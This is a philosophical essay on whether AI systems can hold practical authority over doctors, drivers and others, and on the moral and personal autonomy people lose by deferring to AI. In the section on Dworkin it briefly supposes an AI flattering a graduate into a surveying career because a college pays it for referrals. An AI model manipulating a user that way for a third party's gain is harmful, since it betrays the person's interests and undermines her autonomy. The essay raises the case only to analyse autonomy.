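On Hurd's view, the AI system's verdict gives the doctor strong evidence about which treatment her patient needs, and nothing more. Suppose that she favours drugs, the system recommends surgery, and their mistakes are independent. If she is right in 80 per cent of cases and the system is right in 95 per cent, then in 100 cases the system will be right and she will be wrong 19 times (95 per cent of 20), and the reverse will happen 4 times (5 per cent of 80). The probability that surgery is the right treatment is therefore 19 in 23, or about 83 per cent.

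Raz and Hurd would both tell her to operate, but Raz would say she has a reason not to act on her view that drugs are better, while Hurd would say she should no longer hold that view. Drugs may still look better to her, much as the moon looks bigger near the horizon, but she has good evidence that the appearance is misleading. When she operates, she acts on the balance of reasons as she now sees it.

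It makes no difference whether the system outputs "surgery is probably better" or "you must operate", unless the wording indicates how likely the system is to be right. Even if the system became perfect, the patient's condition would still be what made surgery right.

Hurd allows more reliance on moral advice than Wolff does. She thinks someone can be an expert on what other people ought to do, and that such an expert would need good ways of finding facts, enough time to deliberate and the ability to see what one decision implies for others. An AI system might do well on all of these. But Hurd also requires an expert to be properly motivated, or at least to work under conditions that produce the same results. Her example is trial lawyers, who want to win but may bring out the truth by arguing against each other. A diagnostic system's test results can substitute for good motives, but an AI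 that gives moral advice has no such results.

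## The view that expertise gives no right to command

Strangers sometimes tell people smoking in the street to stop. The stranger is right, and the smoker would follow her own reasons better if she listened. But smokers often respond, "Just who do you think you are?", and Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, thinks they have good reason to be offended.

Hurd would say that the stranger can't command the smoker because nobody can command anybody. Several of Raz's critics think this goes too far. They accept that some people, such as a boss who tells an employee to attend a meeting, have practical authority, but deny that anyone gets it merely by being right more often.

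### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007), a political philosopher who defends democracy, calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which. He asks such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks even a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent. A surgeon who is certain that the man next to her on the bus needs his appendix out still needs his consent to operate.

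An extra premise could fill the gap between expertise and a right to command, for example that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund tests this premise on religion. Under the premise, if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, they could force those laws on everyone else, and the only remaining question would be whether they were right. He thinks the premise is no better when the experts are economists.

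Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" seems a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Even so, both answers could be inadequate. Estlund holds that expertise can justify political authority only if every reasonable point of view could accept the claim to expertise. On his view, an atheist's objection is enough to defeat a claim to know God's will, although objections from crazy or vicious people don't count.

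Reliability still matters on this view. Estlund points out that a jailer has a duty to hold a properly convicted prisoner even if the jury got it wrong, but the jailer would have no such duty if the court had tossed a coin. This is partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. But even if an AI system judged guilt more accurately than juries do, a jailer who ran it on his own laptop would have no right to release prisoners based on its results, because nobody has given the system or the jailer that job.

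### Having to answer to someone

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a related objection to Raz's normal justification thesis, which tests whether people do better by following someone. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) argues that the thesis gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. The idea comes from an older point about blame. Blaming the newest employee for a mistake might be good for morale, but this doesn't make it her fault. In the same way, Darwall thinks, the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't show that she is one.

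For Darwall, having authority over someone includes being entitled to hold him to account. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, and you have grounds for complaint if he doesn't. Darwall calls the reason you give him second-personal, because it depends on what one person may demand of another. You can make this demand without knowing more than he does. Darwall agrees with Raz that an authority's directives pre-empt other reasons, but he thinks they can do so only because people are accountable for ignoring them.

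Darwall also holds that good consequences alone could never give anyone a right to command. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, point out that many moral philosophers would reject this, especially those who think rights ultimately rest on their consequences. The charge that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason therefore won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share much of Darwall's outlook, so Darwall has to rely mostly on his examples.

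In one of Darwall's examples, an alarm clock plays a recorded voice that says "You must get out of bed now!" Its owner may be wise to treat this as a binding order, since she will otherwise be late. But the clock has no authority over her, and she doesn't have to answer to it if she goes back to sleep. Darwall thinks it would make no difference if she hired a person to stand by the bed and say the same thing.

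Star and Delmas side with Raz. They think a life coach who orders a client out of bed at seven can have authority over him, and perhaps even the clock can, provided its directives reliably help people act on reasons they already have. But they add that the client may deserve no blame for staying in bed. By "authority" they mean little more than a source of directives that someone really ought to follow. A diagnostic AI system could easily have authority in this sense, but that wouldn't settle whether a doctor has a duty to obey it.

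Raz replied that he and Darwall were explaining different things. He took Darwall to be interested in who may demand that people perform duties they already have, such as the duty to keep off other people's feet. His own subject was the power to impose new duties. This is a fair reply to the foot example, but it doesn't answer the clock example. If a person may ignore an order without having to answer for it, it is hard to see how the order differs from good advice.

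### A perfect government that nobody wants

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, separates two questions that Raz's test might answer: whether it makes sense for a person to accept someone else's authority, and whether the other person has a right to rule her. A patient who knows no medicine may be justified in letting her doctor's judgment replace her own. Himma says this gives the doctor no right to rule her and gives her no moral duty to comply.

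Himma then imagines someone who is never wrong about morality and only tells people to do what it requires. People ought to do everything this person says, but only because they ought to have done it anyway. This resembles Hurd's view, but unlike her, Himma thinks directives can bind people who have all agreed to an authority and rely on one another's agreement. Such directives can bind even those who would do better by judging for themselves, so superior judgment is neither sufficient nor necessary for authority.

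The perfect moral guide is a slightly unfair test of Raz's view. The guide only repeats what morality already requires, so his directives don't change what anyone ought to do. Raz had in mind authorities who make mistakes and choose between acceptable options, and the question is whether their directives bind people in those cases.

Himma gives a stronger example, comparing two imaginary countries whose citizens are equally good, or equally bad, at working out what they ought to do. In Coercia, the officials pass laws that require exactly what reason requires. But they consider the citizens an inferior race and never listen to them, and the citizens would overthrow the officials if they could. In Consentia, the citizens elect their officials, who consult them before important decisions but judge no better than they do. Raz's test implies that Coercia's government is legitimate but gives no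 support to the legitimacy of Consentia's, which seems the wrong way round.

The officials' racism makes the example too easy. Suppose instead that software governs Coercia, passes the same excellent laws and has no contempt for anyone, and that the citizens vote to switch it off. They are probably making a mistake, but they seem entitled to make it. Raz could agree, since his independence condition allows that it may matter more for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. But this condition makes their freedom depend on how valuable it is for them to govern themselves. Adams thinks the real question is whether they have a *right* to. It might be desirable to let an interior designer into your house, for example, but he may not come in without your permission.

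### Kitchens, classrooms and a hike

Hershovitz (2011), in *The Role of Authority*, argues that being able to do what an authority does isn't enough to make someone an authority. A brilliant cook who walks into a restaurant kitchen has no right to give orders there, but the head chef does, even on a bad night. Hershovitz ties authority to roles such as chef, teacher and parent, and argues that to justify it we have to justify the practices these roles belong to.

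Adams starts from what happens when one person commands another. The commander demands that the other person defer to her, which puts him in an inferior position and leaves him vulnerable to her mistakes. Adams thinks this is justified only if four conditions hold:

- *Duty.* The person under authority already has a duty that is important enough to override his right to decide for himself.
- *Precedence.* He is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the commands than by following his own judgment.
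- *Acceptance.* The commander understands and accepts that she has authority and is responsible for how she uses it.
- *Trustworthiness.* She is competent, and committed to the right reasons, to a degree that matches how vulnerable he becomes by deferring.

The second condition is essentially Raz's test, which Adams accepts as necessary but not sufficient. Suppose you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far from any phone signal, and you find some people unconscious and badly injured. Adams thinks your friend has authority over you because you have a duty to help, she knows how, she takes responsibility for what she tells you to do, and you can trust her. If she mainly wanted to study hiking injuries, she would have no authority, and you should check her instructions as best you can.

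Personal trainers and cooking teachers fail the first condition, because nobody has a duty to get fit or make a good soufflé unless they have promised to. Adams notes that critics worry Raz's view would put us under the authority of such people and of "reliable computers".

### What more could anyone need?

A defender of Raz may find these conditions excessive, since it seems enough that following someone would help me do what I already have most reason to do.

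Star and Delmas describe a stranger who shouts at you to look out because the ice under your feet is giving way. It would be absurd to ask what entitles her to tell you what to do. Similarly, a hiker who refused to press on a wound until the doctor explained who had put her in charge would be behaving appallingly. In emergencies like these, knowing what to do seems to be enough to give someone authority.

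But it isn't clear that the doctor's knowledge gives her a right to command. Suppose she had stayed at home and you had an equally good first-aid program on your phone that worked offline. You would have as strong a duty to follow its instructions, because that would be the best way to help the injured people, who need help. If you ignored it, you would wrong them, not the program. The same reason explains your duty to follow the doctor's instructions when she is there. Perhaps she also has authority over you, as Adams believes, but her knowledge can't be the source of it, since the program offers the same knowledge.

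Suppose a stranger on a train sees your savings account on your phone. You have $10,000 earning 4 per cent a year, while her own investments have reliably earned 7. Over thirty years, your money would grow to about $32,000 at your rate and about $76,000 at hers. She orders you to move it. You would do much better by obeying, but she seems to have no right to command you, and you wouldn't wrong her by ignoring her.

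Raz's defenders can reply that you have no good reason to trust her. Star and Delmas say this about a similar stranger, who has secretly gathered accurate information about someone's life and turns up with instructions. Raz's defenders can also reply that it is good for people to manage their own money. So suppose that an accountant you trust has checked her record, and that you would be happy never to think about money again. You now have an excellent reason to do what she suggests, but she still can't order you to do it. Hiring her wouldn't change that, because she would be working for you.

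If the money instead belonged to an orphan and you were the trustee, you would have a duty to invest it well, and ignoring the stranger might wrong the child. This fits Adams's view that authority depends on an existing duty, although it still seems odd to say the stranger is in command. The train case is a bigger problem for Raz than the emergency case is for his critics, because they can explain why you must help the hikers, but he has trouble explaining why you may ignore the stranger.

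### What a reliable AI would be missing

The doctor who uses a diagnostic AI system is more like the trustee than the saver. She has a duty to her patient and fulfils it more often by following the system, so Adams's first two conditions hold. The third requires commanders to understand what they are doing when they make other people act on their word, and a program that reads scans almost certainly doesn't. Adams says that agents who don't recognise what is at stake lack authority even when people ought to follow their directives for other reasons.

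Adams distinguishes commanding people from being relied on by them. Kant's neighbours may have planned their day around his regular daily walk, but he hadn't asked them to and might not have known. The doctor relies on the AI system in much the same way. She may be right to follow it almost every time, but on this view it can only advise her.

Wolff and Hurd would agree that the system can only advise, but for different reasons. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the doctor gives up any autonomy by following the system, and a command can be a good reason to act if it comes from someone entitled to give it. The conclusion is also less permanent than theirs. Greater reliability wouldn't give the system authority, but other changes might, such as if a future AI could understand and accept the responsibility of command.

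An existing AI might also borrow authority from an institution. Adams allows that a government, which has no character or feelings of its own, can meet the last two conditions through its constitution, its checks and balances and its public explanations of what it does. A hospital could put similar safeguards around a diagnostic system and require its doctors to follow the results. Doctors who had agreed to this when they took the job might well have a duty to obey. But Adams treats an official's authority as delegated from the whole institution, so the authority would be the hospital's.

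*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* asks whether the norms of human relationships, including those of hierarchy, "will, or should" carry over to AI. A boss may give orders to an employee but not the other way round, even when the employee knows more. If a company gives an AI system the boss's role, its staff may start obeying it as they would a manager, whether or not it has any right to be obeyed. The paper also stresses that an AI provider shapes every such relationship. An employee who does what the AI manager says may really be obeying her employer, who has some claim on her. But when someone takes orders from a chatbot at home, the only company behind those orders is the one that supplies the chatbot, and she doesn't work for it.

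## Whether a directive can change what one ought to do

According to Hurd, a directive never gives anyone a new reason to act. At best, it is evidence of reasons people already had. Her critics reply with cases in which the directive does not seem to be evidence of any existing reason. For example, before a country settles which side of the road people drive on, neither side is correct, so there is no correct side for an expert to discover.

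### Choosing between equally good options

Raz used such cases to argue that lawmakers must be more than experts. When several options are equally good, he wrote, "A wise man can tell me which options belong to that set", but the wise man can't say which one to choose until he knows what other people will do. If a legislature were only a wise man, then by announcing that people should drive on the right, it would tell drivers only that the right is acceptable. They already know that, and they know that the left is acceptable too.

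Hurd had answered this argument in an earlier article, *Sovereignty in Silence* (1990). She argued that people can coordinate without a commander, as long as something stands out that each can expect the others to act on. In her example, people planning a picnic each know that the others will stay at home if it looks like rain. They also know that people check the forecast before a picnic, so each can predict from it what the others will do, and they can coordinate without the forecaster telling anyone what to do.

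Hurd thinks laws could work in the same way. If a legislature is usually right about what people ought to do, people will get into the habit of consulting it and will know that others do too. They will then consult it even on questions with no single right answer. When the legislature says to drive on the right, drivers will expect one another to do so, and each will have an ordinary reason to do the same.

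There is some experimental evidence that a source can coordinate people without having authority. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams reports an experiment with a Hawk/Dove game, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. A message helped players to coordinate even when they could see that a random mechanical process had selected it. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than the random one only when the experimenters had chosen that participant on merit, so a reputation for competence seems to help.

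Hurd's reply shows that coordination doesn't require commands, but it leaves room for an announcement to change what people ought to do. A forecast of rain would be evidence of rain even if only one picnicker heard it. But an instruction to drive on the right is no use to a driver unless other drivers have heard it, because it makes the right the correct side only by influencing them. Hurd says that once people have settled on a solution, there is a moral fact about whether to preserve it, and the legislature's words are signs of that fact, but the words also help to cause it. If a driver could have used either side on Monday and ought to keep right on Tuesday, the announcement has changed what she ought to do.

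Hurd can still say that the announcement worked by changing what other drivers would do, and that their conduct, not the command itself, gave the driver her reason. Wolff's passenger on the sinking ship treats the captain's orders in much the same way. To refute Hurd on this point, her critics need a directive that changes what someone ought to do without first changing what other people will do.

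### When each person would rather be the exception

Hurd thinks Raz underestimates the difference between choosing which side of the road to drive on and taking a short cut across a public lawn. Nobody wants to be the only person driving on the left, but many people would like to keep crossing the lawn while everyone else stops.

The evacuation is partly like this. Suppose there are 4,000 drivers. The short road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, while the long road takes 40 minutes however many cars use it. If everyone takes the short road, each trip takes 50 minutes. The AI system sends half the drivers each way, so the short road takes 30 minutes and the long road 40, and everyone gets out sooner. But a driver on the long road would save 10 minutes by switching. She would delay each of the 2,000 drivers on the short road by 0.6 seconds, a total of 20 minutes, though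 none would notice.

Knowing what the others will do won't keep her on the long road, since their choices are the reason she would benefit from switching. Raz thinks a directive can help by giving her a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on the merits of the act. Hurd replies that morality may already provide a reason to cooperate. She draws on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a moral person cooperates on the assumption that others will too, even if that person could get away with cheating. The legislature can inform people who don't realise this, and recommend that courts punish those who realise it but don't care.

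Hurd argues that courts should punish people for breaking moral duties, not for ignoring the legislature's advice. The legislature's view is only evidence of what those duties are, so a court should acquit a defendant who was right about her duty when the legislature was wrong.

This is consistent, but it would make cooperation more fragile. A driver tempted by the short road would know that she could escape a fine by persuading a judge that switching had been right in her case, and that the other drivers knew this too. A town might therefore do better if its courts fined everyone who left the plan. But like Alexander's argument for punishing disobedience, this wouldn't show that the plan had any authority.

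### Making a vague duty precise

A directive can also settle what a vague duty requires. Citizens of a just state may owe it some support, but morality doesn't seem to determine whether they should pay 22 or 23 per cent of their income. Raz held that directives can turn what people merely ought to do into a duty.

Hurd finds it mysterious that people should be bound to do what they ought to do only once a legislature requires it. Nobody thinks murder was permissible before there was a statute against it. People also have a duty not to endanger others, so once there is a convention about which side to drive on, they have a duty to follow it whatever the government says. Similarly, she thinks the duty to support a just government already includes a duty to pay taxes. In her view, a legislature can at most define clearly the duties that people already have.

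This is convincing about murder but less so about taxes, because "define" could mean finding out what the duty was or deciding what it will be. Suppose that any rate from 20 to 25 per cent would be fair, and the legislature picks 23. A man who contributed 21 per cent would have paid a fair share before the law, but now he is two points short. The legislature didn't discover that 23 was the right rate, because no single rate was right before it chose. Hurd also can't easily say that 23 is right because everyone else is paying it, since she claims that the duty to pay taxes exists "independent of others' conformity". That leaves only the legislature's choice to explain why he should pay 23 per cent and not 21.

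Her best response is probably to give up the claim about conformity. If everyone else pays 23 per cent, a man who pays 21 leaves them with slightly more than their share of the burden. She can then say that fixing the tax rate coordinates people, and explain it the same way she explains driving on the right.

This would also explain why making a duty precise often changes nothing when only one person is involved. Suppose a patient needs a check-up within two weeks, any day will do, and an AI system suggests day ten. A doctor who is free on day nine has no reason to wait unless a nurse has arranged to be there on day ten.

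### Giving up the choice

*Autoridad* (Shapiro, 2013), a Spanish translation of Scott Shapiro's English essay "Authority", opens with a story from the Babylonian Talmud. Rabbi Eliezer says that an oven is ritually clean, and the other rabbis disagree. He calls on a carob tree to prove him right, and it flies a hundred cubits through the air. A stream runs backwards for him, and the walls of the schoolhouse begin to fall. A voice from heaven then says that Eliezer is always right about the law. The rabbis reply that the law is not in heaven, because the Torah lets them settle disputes by majority vote, and they excommunicate him.

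Shapiro uses the story to present the anarchist's challenge as a dilemma. Authorities seem to have no power to bind anyone when they are wrong, and that power seems pointless when they are right, because people should do what they say anyway. Even if the rabbis had ruled in Eliezer's favour, his reason for accepting that the oven was clean should have been that it was clean, not that they said so.

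One reply compares following an authority to taking a good bet, in which a person accepts the authority's mistakes in order to be right more often. Shapiro finds this attractive but thinks it doesn't solve the problem. In his view, when authority is valuable for its results, its directives have to work as causal constraints. Someone who has submitted to an authority doesn't consider each directive and choose to obey it, because disobedience is no longer an option for her. Directives are justified by their results only when they stop her from making the decision herself.

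Hurd doubts that people can remove their own options by an act of will, as her discussion of Ulysses showed. But even if they can, Shapiro's account doesn't contradict her central claim. The rope stops Ulysses from steering towards the Sirens, but it doesn't give him a reason not to. Suppose a doctor has somehow made herself unable to depart from an AI system's recommendations, and one recommendation is wrong. She can no longer do what would be best for the patient, but this doesn't make the recommended treatment the right one. Shapiro may have explained why it can be rational to submit, and Hurd could accept that while denying that the directive itself gives anyone a reason to follow it.

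Shapiro treats authority differently when it rests on a duty to respect collective procedures, such as democratic ones. He argues that in these cases the mere fact that other people have demanded something can be a reason to do it, and obedience can show respect for autonomy. This conflicts with Hurd's 1991 view that voting is worthwhile only if it leads to better results.

Even if Shapiro is right, reliability alone would not let an AI's directives change what one ought to do. The voice from heaven is as reliable as an adviser could be, and the rabbis disregard it because it has no place in their procedure. An AI would be in the same position unless the procedure's participants had given it a place.

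### Reasons that were there all along

Enoch thinks that directives only trigger conditional reasons that people already had. In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, he hopes that philosophers who accept this can stop worrying about the law's power to give reasons and work on more serious problems.

Hurd's article contains a good answer to Enoch's account, though she wrote it long before. Suppose a citizen has always had a reason to do whatever a just legislature decides. We can still ask where that reason came from, and Hurd rejects the usual answers, such as gratitude and consent. Enoch's account explains what a directive would do if people had such a reason, but it doesn't show that they have one. Bix reports that Enoch claims only that law sometimes gives reasons.

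Critics also say that the account makes it hard to distinguish commands from threats. A robber who says "Your money or your life" changes the facts so that his victim's existing reason to stay alive becomes a reason to hand over the money. Enoch tries to distinguish the two by the special intention he thinks lies behind a command. If he is right, evacuation software with no intentions could trigger reasons only in the way a price rise does.

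Levenbook writes in a Jotwell review that anyone who thinks directives create new reasons would have to show that the force of those reasons doesn't come from an earlier reason to solve the problem the directive addresses. That looks difficult for a rule to drive on the right, since a driver keeps right because she already had reason not to hit anyone. But it may not matter much whether her reason counts as new, because either way she ought to keep right once the rule is in place, and she didn't have to before.

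### Unjustified or pointless

In *To Do, To Die, To Reason Why*, the legal philosopher Victor Tadros argues that military officers have authority only if soldiers have a duty to obey their orders, not merely a duty to do what those orders happen to require. He thinks soldiers have no such duty and concludes that officers have no authority.

Tadros also argues that the power to give binding orders is either unjustified or pointless. Duties restrict people's freedom, so only strong reasons can justify imposing one. But if there are good enough reasons for an officer to make an act obligatory by ordering it, he argues, there are already good enough reasons for the act to be obligatory without the order.

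Tadros accepts that an order can change a soldier's duties by changing the facts. If a captain shouts at a private to jump into the sea, and the shout startles a child on the shore into falling in, the private may have a duty to jump in and save the child. But nobody would call this an exercise of authority, which for Tadros would have to change the private's duties directly.

A 2023 reply in *Mind* challenges both arguments. It argues that officers can have authority even if soldiers have no duty to obey. Suppose an officer tells a private to guard the north gate, and she goes there because she likes the view. She has complied without obeying, and nobody has grounds for complaint. But if she had gone to the south gate, she would apparently have neglected a duty that she had only because of the order. If that is right, Wolff was wrong to define authority as a right to be obeyed, because a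 right to compliance may be enough.

The reply also casts doubt on the claim that justified authority is pointless. Suppose two guards have two gates to cover. Neither guard has any particular reason to take the north gate, so neither has a duty to. But if each picks a gate at random, they will both end up at the same one half the time, so there is a good reason for someone to have the power to say who goes where, even though neither assignment was obligatory beforehand.

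Tadros could answer that the orders only change the facts, because each guard learns from them where the other will be. To reply, a defender of authority would need an example of an order that binds a soldier even though nobody else will act on it or rely on it, and a convincing one is much harder to find.

### Orders given by mistake

In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Renzo (2025) defends a duty to follow some directives that are wrong. He considers a legitimate state that in good faith orders its citizens to fight a war that is in fact unjust. This case is harder than that of an honest court convicting an innocent person. The prisoner is subject to the court's authority and may have a duty to accept its verdict, but people in another country have no duty to accept being killed because of a foreign government's mistake.

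Renzo thinks the order to fight gives soldiers a real duty, though other duties can outweigh it. He replaces Raz's exclusionary reasons with a presumption. A soldier should set aside the reasons the state was supposed to consider, unless she justifiably believes that it has made a mistake and is sufficiently confident of this. If she does and is, she may weigh all the reasons, and she will normally have to refuse to fight because killing innocent people is so serious. Otherwise, she ought to fight, although the war is unjust.

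Renzo thinks this duty comes mainly from a duty not to expose other people to the dangers of life without a state. States couldn't protect people from those dangers if everyone's duty to obey depended on their own assessment of each directive. He thinks soldiers should still use their judgment, however, and examine an order more closely when the authority seems biased or prone to error, or when a mistake would be grave. Seriously unjust states can't create the duty, and neither can a state that knows its war is unjust. A promise can't bind someone to commit a serious injustice, and Renzo thinks an order can't either.

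Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, objects that this exception depends on how sure the soldier is and ignores how bad the act would be. If obeying would contribute to the collapse of civilisation and little would be lost by disobeying, she shouldn't need extra confidence to refuse. Estlund still largely agrees with Renzo about war. He argues that the view that only death and injury can justify killing also has an awkward implication, since it would forbid a country to defend its sovereignty by killing invaders who were neither personally dangerous nor responsible for the invasion.

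Estlund's objection seems more damaging than he allows. If obeying a mistaken order would be nine times as bad as disobeying a sound one, a soldier who wants to minimise expected harm should disobey when she thinks the order has more than a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. So the confidence she needs to justify disobeying depends on the stakes, including any damage that her disobedience would do to a valuable institution.

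But a soldier who adjusts her standard to the stakes is weighing the reasons Renzo wanted her to leave out, which is what Hurd would have told her to do from the start. If Renzo allows this, his view differs little from Hurd's. He could keep the standard fixed instead, but then he has to accept some terrible results.

His argument also fits the doctor's case poorly. The diagnostic system's mistakes are honest in that nobody intends them, but a doctor who overrides it doesn't push anyone closer to life without a state. Drivers who abandon an evacuation plan whenever they doubt it could cause something a little like that, so Renzo's reason for tolerating errors has more force there. Even so, a driver who can see that her road leads into the fire should turn round.

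### Whether there was already an answer

Suppose the network fails after the evacuation software has sent a single message. One driver receives an instruction to take the short road, and she knows that nobody else has received anything. All the others will crowd onto the short road, so it will take 50 minutes while the long road takes 40. She should ignore the instruction. If the other messages had gone out, the short road would have taken 30 minutes and she would have been right to follow the instruction. So the instruction can change what she ought to do when it is part of a plan that others are following, but not on its own.

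Coin tosses could have the same effect as the AI. Each of the 4,000 drivers could toss a coin and take the short road if it came up heads. About 95 per cent of the time, roughly 1,940 to 2,060 drivers would take the short road, and the difference from an even split would change the drive by less than a minute. If they had all agreed to do this, each would have much the same reason to follow her coin as she has to follow the software, and nobody thinks a coin has authority. The software does better than coins when it has data the drivers lack, such as where the fire is heading, but then it is also giving them information.

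A more reliable system may even be the wrong one to follow. If 3,600 drivers use an old system and 400 have a new one that would produce a better plan if everybody used it, those 400 may do best to follow the old system. In the treatment case, the AI's recommendation is just as useful to a doctor if no other doctor uses the AI, because it only identifies what her patient already needed.

Not all medical questions have an answer in advance. After a train crash, an AI system might decide which of three hospitals each ambulance should go to, and the best hospital for one patient would depend on where the other patients are taken. An evacuation can also raise questions that do have an answer in advance, such as whether a bridge will hold.

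Hurd's claim that directives are only evidence is therefore right about the bridge and the patient who needs surgery, but wrong about the ambulances and the roads. Her claim that nobody has to do something merely because of a command holds in all four cases, since the drivers and ambulance crews get their new reasons from what other people are doing. The strongest evidence against it is the promise to a friend who has died, which seems to bind the person who made it even though nobody is relying on it. But that obligation comes from what the promiser said, and a doctor who has only read an AI's recommendation hasn't promised anything.

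## Whether moral or personal autonomy is at stake

A person can deny that an AI has any right to command and still worry about people who do whatever it tells them. The usual worry is that they give up their autonomy. This could mean their moral autonomy, if they stop judging right and wrong for themselves, which troubled Wolff, or their personal autonomy, if they stop running their own lives. Raz warned against confusing the two. In a passage that *Kant’s Conception of Personal Autonomy* quotes, he calls personal autonomy "a particular ideal of individual well-being" and says that moral autonomy is only very indirectly related to it.

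On Kant's account, the moral laws that people give themselves are the same for everyone, so two people who reason correctly will agree about whether a particular lie is wrong, though they need not agree about whether to become plumbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* adds that most philosophers think a villain can have personal autonomy. A con man who freely chose his trade and plans his own career has shaped his own life, though Kant would say he has failed to live by the moral law.

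### Two accounts of running one's own life

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz describes an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that Raz uses "autonomy" both for a life made this way and for the conditions that make it possible. These conditions are the mental abilities to reason and plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

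Raz uses two examples to show what "adequate" means. The Man in the Pit has only trivial choices, and the Hounded Woman can think only about how to stay alive. Neither is autonomous, even though he makes choices all day and hers are extremely important.

A woman who let an AI system choose her job, her friends and her home, and decided only what to have for dinner, would make the same sort of choices as the Man in the Pit. Unlike him, she could take back the bigger decisions. But Raz thinks the conditions of autonomy are valuable only because people use them, so the fact that she could always ignore the AI isn't a complete answer.

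Gerald Dworkin, the other main source of modern ideas about personal autonomy, paid more attention to whether people stand behind their own desires. According to Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), he held that an autonomous person must identify with her desires after thinking critically about them, and that nobody may have influenced her thinking in a way that makes it alien to her. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is a smoker who wants cigarettes but wishes he didn't. If he can't change his habits, he lacks autonomy about smoking, even though nobody is making him smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that Dworkin later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires and instead required, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they do.

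Suppose an AI recommends that a graduate train as a surveyor. She thinks it over, decides she wants that kind of life, and enrols. Her choice is autonomous by Dworkin's original conditions, even though the idea came from a machine. If the AI had flattered her into it because a surveying college was paying for referrals, her choice would fail the second condition, even if she felt keen. Raz would object too, since he thinks manipulation invades a person's autonomy even when it leaves all her options open.

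Suppose nobody manipulated her, but she enrolled without thinking because the AI is usually right. On Dworkin's later account, she might still be autonomous, since she could have asked herself whether she wanted to be a surveyor. Raz's account seems better here, because an ability she never uses does little to make the life hers.

### Four decisions

People can lose either kind of autonomy without losing the other, and they can delegate a good deal without losing much of either.

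A man with diabetes lets an AI system set his insulin doses. He wants to keep his blood sugar within a safe range, and the system works out how. He hasn't asked it what he ought to do with his life or how he should treat anyone. He may even gain some personal autonomy, because a man who has to think about his blood sugar all day is a little like the Hounded Woman.

Wolff might say that this forfeits autonomy, as he says of trusting his own doctor. But his comparison with mathematicians covers only *moral* obligations, and by that narrower standard the man with diabetes forfeits no autonomy.

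Next, suppose a graduate can't decide between teaching and accountancy, so she does whichever the AI picks. Both are decent jobs, and nobody is relying on her to choose either one. She does nothing wrong, but she has let the AI make one of the biggest decisions of her life.

A nurse discovers that a colleague has been falsifying patients' records. He is a friend with young children, and as far as she knows, no patient has been harmed. She describes the situation to an AI, which recommends reporting him. She does so anonymously, without asking herself whether it is right. Her own life doesn't change, but she has taken the answer to a serious moral question on trust. Wolff would say that she neglected her duty, even if reporting him was right.

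Some decisions involve both moral and personal autonomy. A man is offered a job abroad while his father is dying. If he lets an AI decide whether he goes, it decides what he owes his father as well as where he will live.

| What the AI decides | Moral autonomy | Personal autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A man's insulin doses | No loss, on the narrower standard | No loss, perhaps a gain |
| A graduate's career | No loss | Some loss |
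| Whether a nurse reports a colleague | Some loss | No loss |
| Whether a son leaves his dying father | Some loss | Some loss |

The nurse keeps her personal autonomy only because she asked the AI about one incident. If she let it settle every moral question for thirty years, including whether to forgive her sister and whether to leave her husband, it would be hard to say she was running her own life. Waldron (2005), in *Moral Autonomy and Personal Autonomy*, accepts that moral and personal autonomy concern different things but thinks their overlaps deserve attention.

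The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that AI will erode practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. On the Aristotelian view behind this worry, exercising that ability is part of living well, not just a way to find the right answer. So the nurse would miss out on part of living well by not thinking, even if she had no duty to think. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, replies that machines can't bear responsibility, which gives people a reason to keep deliberating. That is a reason, but people often follow advice without much thought even when they know they will take the blame if it is bad.

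### What a duty forbids and a good allows

Suppose a juror has a duty to make up her own mind about the verdict. She notices that the man beside her is an excellent judge of evidence, so she copies his vote. Even if he is right 95 per cent of the time and she would have been right only 80 per cent of the time, his accuracy doesn't release her from her duty to judge the case herself.

If moral autonomy is a duty of this kind, the nurse can't excuse herself by saying that the AI gives better moral advice than she could. The duty would still allow her to use the AI a great deal. She could ask it what the hospital's rules require, what has happened after similar cases, and what the best argument is for keeping quiet. But she may not take its answer to the moral question on trust.

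Wolff himself isn't as strict as this, since his remarks about his doctor suggest that a large enough benefit can justify giving up autonomy. Most duties are like that, although a small benefit isn't enough to set them aside. A juror could leave in the middle of a trial to save someone's life, but not to catch a film.

Gerald Dworkin (1988), in *Moral autonomy*, also gives a reason to define this duty carefully. He thought philosophers had confused very different ideas under that name, in claims ranging "from the trivially true to the profoundly false". For example, it is trivial that the nurse is the one who has to press "send", but far from trivial that she must reach every moral conclusion without relying on anybody.

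Personal autonomy is easier to trade because it is a good, like health or friendship. People give some of it up whenever they take a job with fixed hours or have a baby. It also comes in degrees, but counting decisions is a bad way to measure it. Someone who makes 1,000 decisions a month could hand over 950 of them, such as what groceries to buy and when to pay the gas bill, and lose almost nothing. The same person may lose a lot by handing over only the decision about whom to marry.

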